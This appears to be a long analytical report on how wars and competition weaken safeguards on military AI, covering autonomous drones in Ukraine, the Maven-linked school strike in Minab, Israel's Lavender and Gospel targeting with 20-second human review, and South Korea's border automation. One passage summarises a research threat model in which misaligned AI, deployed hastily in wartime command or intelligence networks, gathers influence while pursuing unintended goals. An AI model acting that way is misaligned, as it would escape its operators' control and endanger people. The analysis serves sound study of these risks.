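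Military planners elsewhere can draw two opposite lessons from this. One is that a force should not launch a weapon it cannot recall at a place where civilians gather. The other is that jamming could not have cut those drones off from their pilots, because they had none. Ukraine seems to have at least partly drawn the second lesson. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said it is testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

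The parts were also easy to get. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia's minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Export limits that failed to keep it out of a heavily sanctioned country will not stop a middle power that can simply order one.

### The school in Minab

The Iran war also led onlookers to envy the speed of American strikes. When the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting and command software from the US company Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds or less, although many teams were working at once.

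By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A government that copies the targeting system will get the same rate of fire but may not win.

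On the first day of the war in Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, explains why the tolls differ. The weapon was a Tomahawk missile, which only the United States was firing in that war. In May Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

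A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a US strike in Iran was a war crime, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), legal scholar Gabor Rona argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

The basic error behind the strike on the Iranian primary school seems to have been outdated information. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American press report, cites US officials saying that analysts had classed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

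The software's role is disputed. According to the same officials, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they describe different programs or different people.

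It is also not settled whether AI proposed the school in Minab as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site, and says that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says that investigators examined whether AI was to blame. It also says that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

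Overworked people also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing routines can make that error happen faster. He cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so suppliers do not build them.

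That last remark is directly relevant to countries now shopping for such systems. On either version of the Minab story, someone needed time to look at a recent photograph, but the system was meant to save time. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the strike was a failure of image recognition, which a better model would fix. Within weeks, a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

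### From regional wars to a wider competition

Writing in August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues try to work out how much such wars raise the risk of catastrophe. In one path they describe, armies develop AI weapons while fighting, the weapons and know-how spread, and rivals elsewhere feel pressure to match them. That competition might then make a war between great powers more likely.

They express this as a product of three numbers: the effect of regional wars, the normal rate of great-power crises, and the share of those crises that end in war. The first is a multiplier, where 1 means no effect. For illustration, if there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious crisis in some period and 4 per cent of crises lead to war, the risk of war is 2 per cent, and a multiplier of 1.25 would raise it to 2.5 per cent. The researchers do not estimate the multiplier and ask only whether it is likely to go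 up.

They are confident about the early part of the chain, calling it "close to certain" that regional wars speed the development and spread of military AI, and they give good examples. By their account, about four-fifths of the key electronic parts in Russia's drones come from China, and North Korea has promised up to 12,000 workers for a Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones. Lessons from the use of Iran's Shahed designs in Ukraine shape weapons that later reach the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

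All of these examples involve countries that are fighting or helping someone who is. The claim that militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems as drones proved decisive is made in one sentence, and its source is a January 2025 commentary on the drone race inside Ukraine. This claim matters most for a country like Japan or Australia, but it has the least evidence.

The step from competition to great-power war is weaker than the earlier steps in the argument. Cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks extremely expensive in Ukraine, and if AI mostly helps defenders, its spread could make war less attractive. Competition could plausibly raise the risk of great-power war, but the increase is uncertain and possibly modest.

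Another route in the paper involves deployment pressure and AI systems with objectives that their makers did not intend. People could easily mistake it for an account of cases like Minab. Regional wars are often long, and delay is damaging. If making an AI system reliably do what its operators want takes time or reduces its performance, a government at war may skip some of that work and deploy the system in its command, logistics or intelligence networks. There it could gather information and gain influence while pursuing the wrong goals.

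Kempkey and colleagues consider this the most speculative part of their study and do not express it as a formula. There is little history to learn from because the danger lies mostly in the future. The argument also assumes that safety reduces speed or capability, which may not be true. War could make commanders more cautious, because an unpredictable system can cause its own side to lose a battle. The researchers are also unsure whether regional wars add much to the pressure that ordinary AI competition would create by itself. Finally, the argument depends on these countries obtaining very capable AI.

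Zaporizhzhia and Minab both fit a simpler version of this route, in which people in a hurry give up a check they would otherwise keep. Neither is evidence for the route itself, because no one suggests that the software in either case had aims of its own.

### Would they have bought the weapons anyway?

Countries may simply be modernising in parallel, and their spending may owe little to any particular war. On this view, every large army was going to buy drones and AI in the 2020s, much as every large army once bought trucks. The Pentagon began Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage, five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

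A war alarms other countries in two ways. Its outbreak shows that a neighbour can attack, and the fighting shows which weapons work. A government that responds only to the attack may buy more weapons of every kind, without giving AI priority.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably led Poland to raise the spending target in a defence law it was already preparing. The government presented a draft of the Homeland Defence Act with a lower target in October 2021. On 18 March 2022, three weeks after the invasion, the president signed the act, which required military spending of at least 3 per cent of GDP from 2023.

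Germany's record is mixed. On 27 February 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz told parliament that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a turning point and announced a special fund of €100 billion for the armed forces. Much of the money went to conventional equipment such as F-35 fighters and heavy helicopters. In the same speech Scholz welcomed the contract for the Eurodrone, a large European surveillance drone. But governments had been planning the Eurodrone for years, and the contract was signed on the day the invasion began, so the war is very unlikely to have prompted it.

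Scholz also promised to press on with armed Heron drones from Israel, and here the war does seem to have mattered. In December 2020 his party had refused to arm them and asked for more debate. In April 2022, six weeks after the speech, parliament's committees approved the missiles. The Heron has a remote pilot, so the decision was not about autonomy, but it shows that a war can quickly end a long argument about restraint.

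Japan comes closest to the full pattern. Its government adopted new security and defence strategies on 16 December 2022, arguing that Russia had attacked partly because Ukraine's defences were too weak to deter it. The accompanying plan provided about ¥43 trillion over five years, including roughly ¥1 trillion for uncrewed systems, about ten times as much as in the previous plan. Routine modernisation is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise. But uncrewed systems were only about 2 per cent of the total, and Japan had other reasons for the increase, including China's military build-up and a shortage of recruits.

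In all three countries, the war seems to have changed the timing and size of existing plans more than it created new ones. Those changes may still be what matters for safety, since buying a weapon sooner can leave less time to test it. But a ministry with more money can also hire more test engineers, and none of these decisions required anyone to cut a trial short.

Parallel modernisation explains the British agreement less well. Britain would no doubt have trained military AI on some data anyway, but the Avengers archive exists only because Ukraine has spent years filming a war.

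## Israel: war and shorter human review of targets

Since October 2023 Israel has fought in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, and its army has used AI to help find or plan strikes in each war. These wars provide the most detailed public record from any middle power of what happens to human review when an army is in a hurry. Most of that record comes from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously, and the army disputes much of it.

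### Staying ahead of larger neighbours

Israel has about 10 million people, Iran about 90 million and Egypt more than 100 million. Israeli planners have long assumed that they cannot match such countries in numbers and must beat them with better technology, intelligence and training. Yaakov Lappin, writing for the news agency JNS in January 2025, describes this qualitative superiority as central to Israel's defence strategy. Since 2008, American law has required the US government to preserve Israel's "qualitative military edge" when selling arms in the region. The law defines that edge as the ability to defeat any credible conventional threat, from states or armed groups, with minimal damage and casualties. Under that definition, Israel can lose its edge by suffering heavy casualties, even if no neighbour acquires better weapons.

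Israel's defence ministry created an AI and Autonomy Administration on 1 January 2025, inside the directorate that runs its weapons research. According to the ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), the office leads research, development and force building in this field for all branches of the military, and is meant in part to keep the army's "operational edge". It was the ministry's first new administration in more than two decades.

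The army's directorate for computing and communications gained an AI division, Bina, in a reorganisation at the end of 2025, according to Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*. Bina built Genie, a chatbot for classified networks that summarises documents and, during the 2026 Iran war, advised commanders on managing combat. Calcalist's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* reports that Eyal Zamir, who set up the ministry's administration and is now the army's chief of staff, plans to open a separate branch for unmanned systems and AI by early December 2026.

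Speed is official policy. On 2 December 2026 the ministry's director-general, Amir Baram, said it was shortening procurement because "bureaucracy that slows down the battlefield is a security risk", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons*. That bureaucracy may include both duplicated paperwork and testing, and Baram did not say which the ministry would cut. The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-MAFAT official* reports a former research directorate official's claim that the army added AI to 30 per cent of its systems within a year of the October 2023 attack. A year is far too short for the kind of trials an aircraft goes through, although a new software feature on an existing system may need less testing.

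### From phone records to an air strike

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. In the air campaign that followed, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used the decision-support systems Gospel and Lavender. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects to attack, while Lavender holds information on people.

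Much of the public detail comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find targets. A New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

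The process begins with data from phones in Gaza, which Israel can tap and track because it controls the networks, and from drone footage, satellite pictures and older intelligence files.

Software then turns the data into suggestions. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, Lavender learned the features shared by known members of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of useful features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Someone chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a suspect. At its peak, the list of suspects reportedly held 37,000 people.

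By these accounts, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. After that, officers did not have to examine why the software had picked someone. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the voice on the phone was a man's. Because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, a woman's voice meant a mistake, but this check could not catch a man who was wrongly listed.

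Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a suspect came home. Officers then compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with the number the rules allowed. Two of the sources said the limit in the first weeks was 15 or 20 for a junior militant and above 100 for several senior commanders. A commander then approved the strike, sometimes with a military lawyer's advice. An aircraft carried it out, often hours after anyone had last checked who was there.

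A 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people. The true number may be higher, because the rate comes from one check at one time and officers later moved the threshold. B. said that on days with too few targets they attacked people with lower scores. Lowering a threshold almost always raises the error rate, because the people it adds are those with the weakest evidence against them. Suppose that 20,000 people clear a strict threshold and 10 per cent of them are wrongly listed, which makes 2,000 mistakes. If a looser threshold adds 17,000 people and 30 per cent of those are wrongly listed (an invented figure), there are 5,100 more mistakes and the error rate for the whole list is 19 per cent. One source also said that the training data included civil defence workers, so the software would have tended to pick out more people like them.

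Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or about twelve days for 300 officers working ten hours a day. Israel's targeting directorate has hundreds of staff, but they had other work and many checks needed Arabic speakers, so the work would have taken more than twelve days. Still, a longer review seems to have been possible. Another officer defended the short check to +972 Magazine, saying a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time.

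The sources disagree about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said the army gave general approval to use Lavender's list about two weeks into the war. They may have been describing different units, or one of them may have misremembered.

### What the army denies

In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said that being in it did not make a person a target. The IDF (2024) described its official procedure in a longer account that June, which it updated in October 2026. An analyst must examine each suggested target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the harm to civilians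 in that case. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that in September 2026 the army, responding to a film called *NAZA*, repeated that trained people and not AI choose its targets.

Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers said before the criticism began. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. In November 2023 the army advertised Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly, but it now stresses that the program cannot produce any on its own.

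The denial about procedure is more plausible. Kingsley found that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed that a person was a militant only after hearing them talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The army told the Times that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. So the written rule probably existed throughout, but some units did not follow it, whether or not anyone senior had told them they could. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from a British defence institute, adds that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

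### Software, rules and shock

People who blame AI for the destruction in Gaza usually point to the number of strikes, which was extraordinarily high. The table gives figures +972 Magazine collected for Israel's five air campaigns there, along with daily averages calculated from them.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
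| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The army first used Gospel in 2021, and the daily rate that year was lower than in 2008 or 2012. Aviv Kochavi, then the chief of staff, later said the machine had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 campaign, compared with 50 a year at some earlier times. Yet intelligence sources said the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after ten days. The software sped up the search, but the rules still excluded most of what it could have found, because the army did not regularly bomb junior militants' homes.

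That changed at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, within hours of the attack. Kingsley reports that the high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike any Hamas fighter, however junior, and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts, officers had approved many strikes only when they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached 10. A second order on 8 October capped the total number of civilians put at risk at 500 a day, but the army removed the cap two days later. These changes did not depend on Lavender's list, which, by the officers' account, received general approval about two weeks into the war.

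Two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, show the effect of the new rules most clearly. Before bombing his home in 2014, the army phoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, it gave no warning before bombing the house where he was visiting relatives, and killed him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old baby. Israel had known who he was for years, so it did not need AI to identify him.

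Software also explains little about the bombing of high-rise buildings. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", mostly towers and public buildings. Sources who had planned such attacks said the purpose was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Israel hit nine of them in the whole 2021 campaign, when it already had the software.

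Within days, the air force used up much of its vetted "target bank", a database of hundreds of militants and places, and software became more important. Without software to supply new names quickly, the permission to risk 20 civilians would have applied to a far shorter list. B. also told +972 Magazine that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants and did not know who they were. The high command might not have made all of them targets if it had believed that nobody could find them, so the software may have helped to loosen the rules, although no source says so directly.

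Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, adds that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. There is some support for this in +972 Magazine, where one source said that officers looked for high-rises in which half a floor had some link to Hamas, and that the link was an excuse to destroy the building. But planners can use such an excuse without AI, and the magazine's sources were describing earlier wars.

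The third cause was the shock of the attack. A senior officer told the Times that the high command changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat, and that it also feared an invasion from Lebanon. Five senior officers described the mood with the same phrase, "harbu darbu", which means attacking without restraint. Two officers who spoke to +972 Magazine used the word "revenge". Public feeling had once pushed for stricter rules. In 2002 Israel killed a Hamas leader with a bomb that also killed 16 other people, 11 of them children, which caused an uproar in Israel. The next year the army used a much smaller bomb on a meeting of Hamas's leaders, and they escaped.

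The army tightened its rules again on 5 November 2023, when it began to require special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a junior militant who posed no immediate threat. By late January 2024 nearly all such deadly strikes needed special permission. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023, and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May. By then the air force was also short of guidance kits, the United States was pressing for restraint, and most homes in Gaza were already in ruins. Munitions use fell sixfold without any reported withdrawal of the software, which suggests that the software never determined the rate of bombing by itself.

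### Which safeguards gave way

Human review changed the most. The software made a 20-second check possible by presenting names that already looked like findings, but commanders decided that 20 seconds was enough. According to the officers, the same commanders approved the list for general use.

Testing also suffered. The check of several hundred names, with its 90 per cent result, measured only whether the people on the list had links to Hamas. It could not show whether a suspect still had the phone that the army was tracking, or how many relatives were asleep in the house. The army put other tools into use even faster. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a New York Times report of April 2025, says that the army cleared AI technology for use immediately after the attack. Israel had developed one tool a decade earlier but never used it. Shortly after engineers added AI to it, the tool helped to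 find Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strike that killed Biari also killed at least 125 other people, according to an estimate by the monitoring group Airwars.

Legal review is harder to assess. Israel is not a party to the protocol that requires it, and the IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database. A party would arguably have to review software like this, because the duty also covers new methods of warfare. The legal check on individual attacks changed more visibly. An officer told +972 Magazine that the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so many civilian deaths. The IDF says it weighs each strike separately.

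The bombing itself did not change Israel's export limits, though the former official quoted on the spread of AI also says that European buyers now want Israeli systems that have been used in combat. Israel also did not leave any international agreement on military AI to carry out the bombing.

Without checks after a strike, nobody can tell whether the five safeguards work, and the five do not include such checks. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians, even in its own reviews. By December 2024, a panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes. The army had dismissed two officers over an attack that killed foreign aid workers, and prosecutors had charged no one. The IDF's October 2026 account of its targeting cites no findings from that panel.

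### Does AI make strikes more precise?

The IDF says that its tools make mistakes less likely because they bring together more intelligence than one analyst could read in time, giving the analyst fuller and more recent information. In November 2023 a senior intelligence official said that Gospel made it possible to do great damage to the enemy with minimal harm to non-combatants. The argument is reasonable in principle. B., who criticised much of what happened, still trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software that saves an analyst an hour could free that hour for finding out who else is in the building. Some officers did check this by hacking a suspect's phone to listen to the people nearby, and could sometimes tell how many floors the person had climbed.

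Strikes on homes also killed mostly civilians before Gospel existed. An AP investigation found that about 89 per cent of those killed in strikes on family homes in 2014 were unarmed residents. AI therefore cannot be blamed for every family killed in 2023.

Even when the army chooses the right target, it can kill many civilians. On 16 November 2023 it bombed a large house on the edge of Gaza City. The army said it was aiming at a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, but 52 people were sheltering there at the time of the strike. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Officers often estimated how many civilians were in a building by taking the number who had lived there before the war and assuming that they had left at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood. They estimated that rate from phone signals in 620 sectors of Gaza.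 The Malakas' neighbourhood was nearly empty, so the method would have suggested that only a few people were in the house. It did not account for displaced relatives crowding into one house, and the phone network had failed several hours before the strike.

Starting that month, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that the method was badly inaccurate. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four of the Israeli army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

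The type of bomb also matters more to a target's neighbours than who the target is. In the first two weeks of the war, 90 per cent of the munitions Israel dropped were 1,000- and 2,000-pound bombs. The IDF says that a clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, but three sources told +972 Magazine that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the more expensive guided ones. A guided one-ton bomb still destroys the building it hits, as one did at the al-Najjar house.

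Testing whether the software reduces mistakes would mean comparing strikes made with and without it, which requires a count of the people each strike killed. The army rarely made such counts, and its published account gives no error rates. The claim of greater precision may be true of an analyst's work on a single target, but nobody outside the army can check it. Evidence from the campaign as a whole goes against the claim. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

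### Lebanon and Iran

Israel's later wars show the same technical skill and the same problem with how the army uses it. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, a May 2026 Los Angeles Times report by Bulos, describes how phone data led to strikes on people in Lebanon, much as in Gaza. New Lines' *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* covers attacks in and around Beirut in which the damage ranged from a single destroyed room to flattened residential buildings. Since the army was able to destroy a single room, the weapons it chose or the harm it was willing to accept are more likely to explain the flattened buildings than a lack of precision.

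In the Iran war, the main change was in planning. A program called Loham matches the list of targets with the available aircraft, bombs and fuel, so that commanders can plan waves of hundreds of aircraft. Ynet reported in March 2026 that the campaign had hit more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, although that total may include American strikes. A senior official told Ynet that neither the pace nor the precision would have been possible without automated tools. The IDF says, as it did about Gaza, that a person always makes the final decision to fire, but this does not specify how long that person spends checking each target. Launchers and air bases are usually easier to identify than junior militants, so a quick check may do less harm in Iran than in Gaza, but the American strike on the school in Minab shows that it can still do great harm.

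### Afraid of losing a lead

Fear of falling behind does not easily explain why Israel became less careful. Hamas had no air force and no AI targeting system like Israel's Gospel. In the 2013 racing model, a leader that far ahead takes every precaution, but Israel loosened its precautions within hours of the October 7 attack. One reason is that the people harmed by Lavender's mistakes lived in Gaza, not Israel.

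Another is that Israel's technological lead had just failed to protect it. The attackers of 7 October used cheap drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border, and bulldozers to break through the fence. By the standard in the American law, which counts casualties as well as victories, Israel lost its edge that day to an enemy with far worse technology. Its commanders had good reason to be afraid, but nothing in the officers' accounts of those weeks suggests that they were worried about a rival's AI.

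Fear of a second enemy could even limit the bombing, though it may not make an army choose its targets more carefully. E. told +972 Magazine that the army stopped attacking junior militants mainly to save bombs for an expected war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

The fear of losing a lead explains the years before and after the attack better. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that the army founded its targeting directorate in 2019 because it had run short of targets in earlier wars. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 called human staff a "bottleneck". So the wish to shorten human review came before the attack, and the attack removed much of the resistance to it. Baram has since said that Israel used up some of its surprises in three years of war and must invent many new ones. A lead that rests on surprise shrinks with use because surviving enemies have seen how it works, so each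 war gives Israel a reason to field the next system sooner.

The next systems may leave less for a person to review. Zamir says the new branch's machines will work beside soldiers or carry out missions independently, and will save lives. An officer with 20 seconds to review a target could still refuse the strike. If the machines also chose targets on independent missions, nobody would have even that long, though Zamir has not said they will.

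## South Korea: a shrinking army beside a hostile neighbour

The pressure on South Korea's safeguards for military AI builds slowly and comes from one of the world's lowest birth rates. The army drafts almost every able-bodied young man, and there are fewer of them each decade. North Korea, by the South's estimate, has about 1.28 million people under arms. South Korea has not fought a full-scale war on its own territory since the 1953 armistice, and has recently experienced nothing like the pace of Israel's bombing of Gaza.

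### The conscripts of 2043 are already born

*병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* (Song, 2026), a Korean report on the army's restructuring, gives the defence ministry's count of 20-year-old men available for service.

| Year | Men aged 20 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 332,000 | |
| 2022 | 257,000 | −23% |
| 2035 | 228,000 | −31% |
| 2043 | 120,000 | −64% |

The last figure involves little forecasting, since the men who will turn 20 in 2043 were born in 2023. Fewer than 120,000 will become conscripts, because some will fail the medical and others will become officers or do alternative service. The decline also speeds up, with the pool shrinking by 11 per cent in the 13 years to 2035 and then by nearly half in the next eight.

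Active strength has already fallen from about 563,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in mid-2025. Including civilian staff and standing reservists, the ministry wants a total of about 500,000 people by 2040, down from 560,000 now. It also wants to reduce the share of conscripts among active troops from 60 per cent to 37 per cent by 2040, with officers and non-commissioned officers (NCOs) making up the rest.

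Part of the shortage is a political choice. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) describes the president's proposal to cut ordinary service from 18 months to 10 and to expand the corps of technically trained NCOs, who would serve 36 months. If all 120,000 men of 2043 served 18 months, 180,000 would be in uniform at any one time, compared with 100,000 if all served 10 months. Under the proposal, about 31 per cent of recruits would have to choose the 36-month term to keep the number at 180,000.

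Drafting women would also fill much of the gap. Lawmakers revived the debate over doing so in October 2026 (Park, 2026, *Should women serve?*). It is easier to win voters' support for buying machines than for longer service or a wider draft, which helps explain why the ministry relies so heavily on machines.

### Ten kilometres of fence

The border is the clearest case of machines replacing soldiers. About 22,000 troops guard the fences and outposts south of the demilitarised zone, the strip roughly four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, set a goal of cutting that number to about 6,000 by around 2040, with a review at each stage of how well the arrangement works.

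The border is roughly 250 kilometres long, so a ten-kilometre sector has about 880 soldiers today and would have 240. If they work in three shifts, the number on duty at once would fall from about 290 to 80, and some of those on duty are cooks, drivers and commanders.

Soldiers now stand watch and walk the fence looking for cuts and footprints, with help from cameras and fence sensors. Under the plan, software will take over the watching by monitoring the feeds constantly and flagging anything unusual, and a mobile team will go to the spot. People will still decide how to respond.

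Three failures in Goseong, on the east coast, show how this can go wrong. In November 2020 a North Korean climbed the border fence, and a loose screw kept the sensor from sounding an alarm. Troops found him about 14 hours later. In February 2021 cameras recorded a man ten times after he had swum south, and soldiers missed the first eight. On New Year's Day 2022 the man who had crossed in 2020 climbed back over the fence to the North. The alarm worked this time, but the team that came to check saw nothing wrong and left.

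Software would probably have caught the swimmer sooner because its attention doesn't lapse. It would not have helped in the third case, where the detection was correct and the human check failed. A force of 6,000 could cope with an ordinary night. If the software raised 500 false alarms along the whole border in a night, and two people spent half an hour on each, that would take 500 person-hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. But if hundreds of real alarms came at once, there would be too few soldiers to answer them, and the army would be strongly tempted to use guns that could fire on their own.

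### The sentry guns

In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a fixed robot with cameras, a microphone and a machine gun that could ask strangers for a password. The army tested it in the demilitarised zone in 2010.

Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1 robot could fire by itself. In 2007 one of its engineers told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that a person should make the final decision to shoot, but the magazine also reported that the robot had an automatic mode. In 2010 a company spokesman told Stars and Stripes, the US military's newspaper, that the robots could not fire automatically at what they detected. The company may have removed the mode or disabled it for the army, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The SGR-A1 would be an autonomous weapon only with the mode on, and an observer at the fence could not tell whether it was on.

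An automatic gun in the zone would need to tell a raid from other crossings. Defenders of the automatic mode could argue that identification is simple because nobody is supposed to be there, but defectors and lost soldiers cross the zone. Several times since June 2024, North Korean work parties have also strayed over the line and gone back after South Korean troops fired warning shots.

A second Korean firm, DoDAAM, made a larger turret, the Super aEgis II, and sold it abroad. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the first version could fire on its own, but that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake. The firm added a password that an operator must enter before the turret can fire. These buyers chose safety over speed, unlike the competitors in the racing models, but they were guarding fixed sites in peacetime and had little to lose by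 waiting a few seconds.

In both cases a person stayed in control because a company or its customers wanted that. No Korean law required it, and a software change would be enough to reverse the decision.

### The boycott of KAIST

The second test of restraint came from academics. In February 2018 KAIST, the country's leading technical university, opened a military AI laboratory with Hanwha Systems, part of a conglomerate that made cluster munitions. The laboratory's projects included command software, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, and object recognition and tracking. The Korea Times described the venture as joining the global competition to develop autonomous weapons.

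That April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work on joint projects until its president promised that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers called off the boycott within days, after the president, Shin Sung-chul, gave that assurance and said KAIST had no intention of building "killer robots".

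KAIST kept the laboratory, and its promise is hard to check because the same vehicle-tracking software can be used in a drone that a pilot aims or one that aims itself. Still, the researchers got a public commitment in about a week, faster than any treaty. They succeeded because a university needs foreign colleagues, whereas an arms company needs them much less and an army hardly needs them at all.

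KAIST and Hanwha Systems are both in the ministry's current programme. Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, reports that KAIST supports a planned military centre in Daejeon for agentic AI, which is software that carries out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. The ministry has chosen Hanwha Systems as its partner for a command system built on a language model. These projects don't break the 2018 promise because they aren't weapons.

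### What the ministry is buying

The defence ministry's 2023 reform plan, Defence Innovation 4.0, set out to move teams of crewed and uncrewed systems from remote control to partial autonomy and then to autonomy. The government's national AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists AI-based defence among 12 strategic fields. According to *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정* (Financial News, 2026), the ministry told parliament in October that it had created an AI planning bureau and a new assistant minister's post to coordinate AI work from purchase to use.

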